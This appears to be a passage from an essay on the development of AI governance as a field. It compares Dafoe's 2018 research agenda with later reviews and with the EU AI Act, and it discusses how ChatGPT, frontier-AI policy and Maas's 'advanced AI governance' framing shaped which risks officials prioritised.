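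| Topic | 2018 agenda | Reviews | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that escapes human control | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Races and war between states | Yes | Yes | No |
| Surveillance and repression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Job loss and unequal gains | Yes | Yes | No |
| Market power of a few firms | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Control of personal data | Partly | Yes | Partly |
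| Copyright | No | Yes | Yes |
| Working conditions of data labelers | No | Yes | No |
| Interests of poorer countries | Partly | Yes | No |

Dafoe covered power and catastrophe well but said little about rights and working conditions. He discussed discrimination only through the Google Photos case and a footnote citing a paper on equal opportunity in machine learning. He asked whether companies were patenting their AI innovations, but did not ask whose work they were copying to train AI systems.

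The comparison is somewhat unfair to him because it sets one report against three later publications, two of which came out after ChatGPT. It also depends on the choice of topics. A list that included forecasting, treaty verification and the stability of nuclear deterrence would have made the reviews look narrow.

The AI Act fits neither pattern. It began as a product safety law that sorts AI by its uses. Companies and public bodies face strict rules when they use AI in hiring, education, credit, welfare or policing, and the Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Developers of general-purpose models need a copyright policy, and they have extra duties if training the model took a very large amount of computing power (normally more than 10^25 operations). These extra duties come closest to Dafoe's concerns, because the risks they address include loss of human control. But the Act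 exempts military AI and has no provisions for sharing AI's profits. The European Union covers some of the missing topics in other laws, such as those on data protection and large digital platforms.

Veale had criticized the draft Act for giving people few new rights. The final version lets people complain to a regulator and sometimes demand an explanation of a decision that affects them. Companies can still certify most of their high-risk systems themselves, which Veale had also objected to. If the Oxford program had persuaded European legislators that only extreme risks mattered, they would have written a very different law.

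### ChatGPT and other causes

The timing suggests that the program was not the main cause of the focus on leading developers. Büthe and colleagues published their review in early November 2022, more than four years after Dafoe's agenda, and still described a broad field that included data, platforms, jobs, fabricated images and weapons. They cited an OECD count of 1,459 policy measures on AI and suggested that governments might do better to regulate AI's uses and abuses than the technology itself. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and a year later the British government built its AI summit around "frontier AI".

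Maas attributes the spread of new terms, including "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI", especially to the success of large language models. The way companies built these models also affected what researchers studied. Some early writers on governance had expected advanced AI to come from a scientific breakthrough or a program that improves itself. A small team might have achieved either, and controls on chips would have done little to prevent that. Companies instead made progress mainly by training models with more and more computing power, which few of them could afford. Anyone studying the most capable systems then had to study those few companies.

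But ChatGPT does not fully explain how governments approached AI. European governments had begun to discuss rules for general-purpose AI in late 2021, a year before its release. ChatGPT also raised questions about copyright, schoolwork and misinformation, so governments could have responded to it without giving much thought to catastrophe. People from the Oxford circle had ideas about extreme risks ready when officials started to ask. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper whose first author was Markus Anderljung of GovAI, proposed safety standards and government oversight for the most capable models. ChatGPT made AI governance urgent, but the program's alumni and successor probably helped to determine which of AI's dangers officials took most seriously.

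Veale argued that AI companies had their own reasons to take part, because a firm that looks cooperative about regulation gets access to senior politicians and can then influence the rules on related subjects such as online platforms.

### "Advanced AI governance" as a separate field

Some researchers now call the kind of work the Oxford program did "advanced AI governance", a more specific name that no longer implies this work is the whole of AI governance. Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI governance* (2023), defines the field as the study and shaping of the norms, laws and institutions that affect AI, in ways that help the world choose the role of advanced AI and "navigate the transition to that world". The wording is close to Dafoe's in 2018.

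Maas counts research on today's AI, and even on other technologies, as part of the field if it offers lessons for advanced AI, whatever the researchers' own concerns were. A historian of aviation safety could therefore contribute without ever having thought about AI.

Maas estimates that the review captures at best about 70% of the research on many of its questions, and a significant part of the field's important work is unpublished. Leaving work unpublished makes it harder for the field to broaden, because outsiders cannot read, use or criticize it.

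The vocabulary is another obstacle. Maas's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and the choice between them can have legal consequences. If a law covers only "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones at any given time, a dangerous model could fall outside it as soon as better ones appear.

Maas returned to the wider name for his Oxford University Press book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. The Institute for Law & AI's summary of the book describes its subject as changes in how people use AI, changes AI makes to international law, and changes in the politics of the institutions that deal with AI. The number of these institutions is growing. Lawfare called the landscape "already fragmented" when companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft set up a foundation for AI agents in December 2025.

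A separate name makes research on extreme risks easier to describe honestly. But researchers who adopt it will have less reason to read the work on labor, data and discrimination that the broad field Dafoe described in 2022 would have included.
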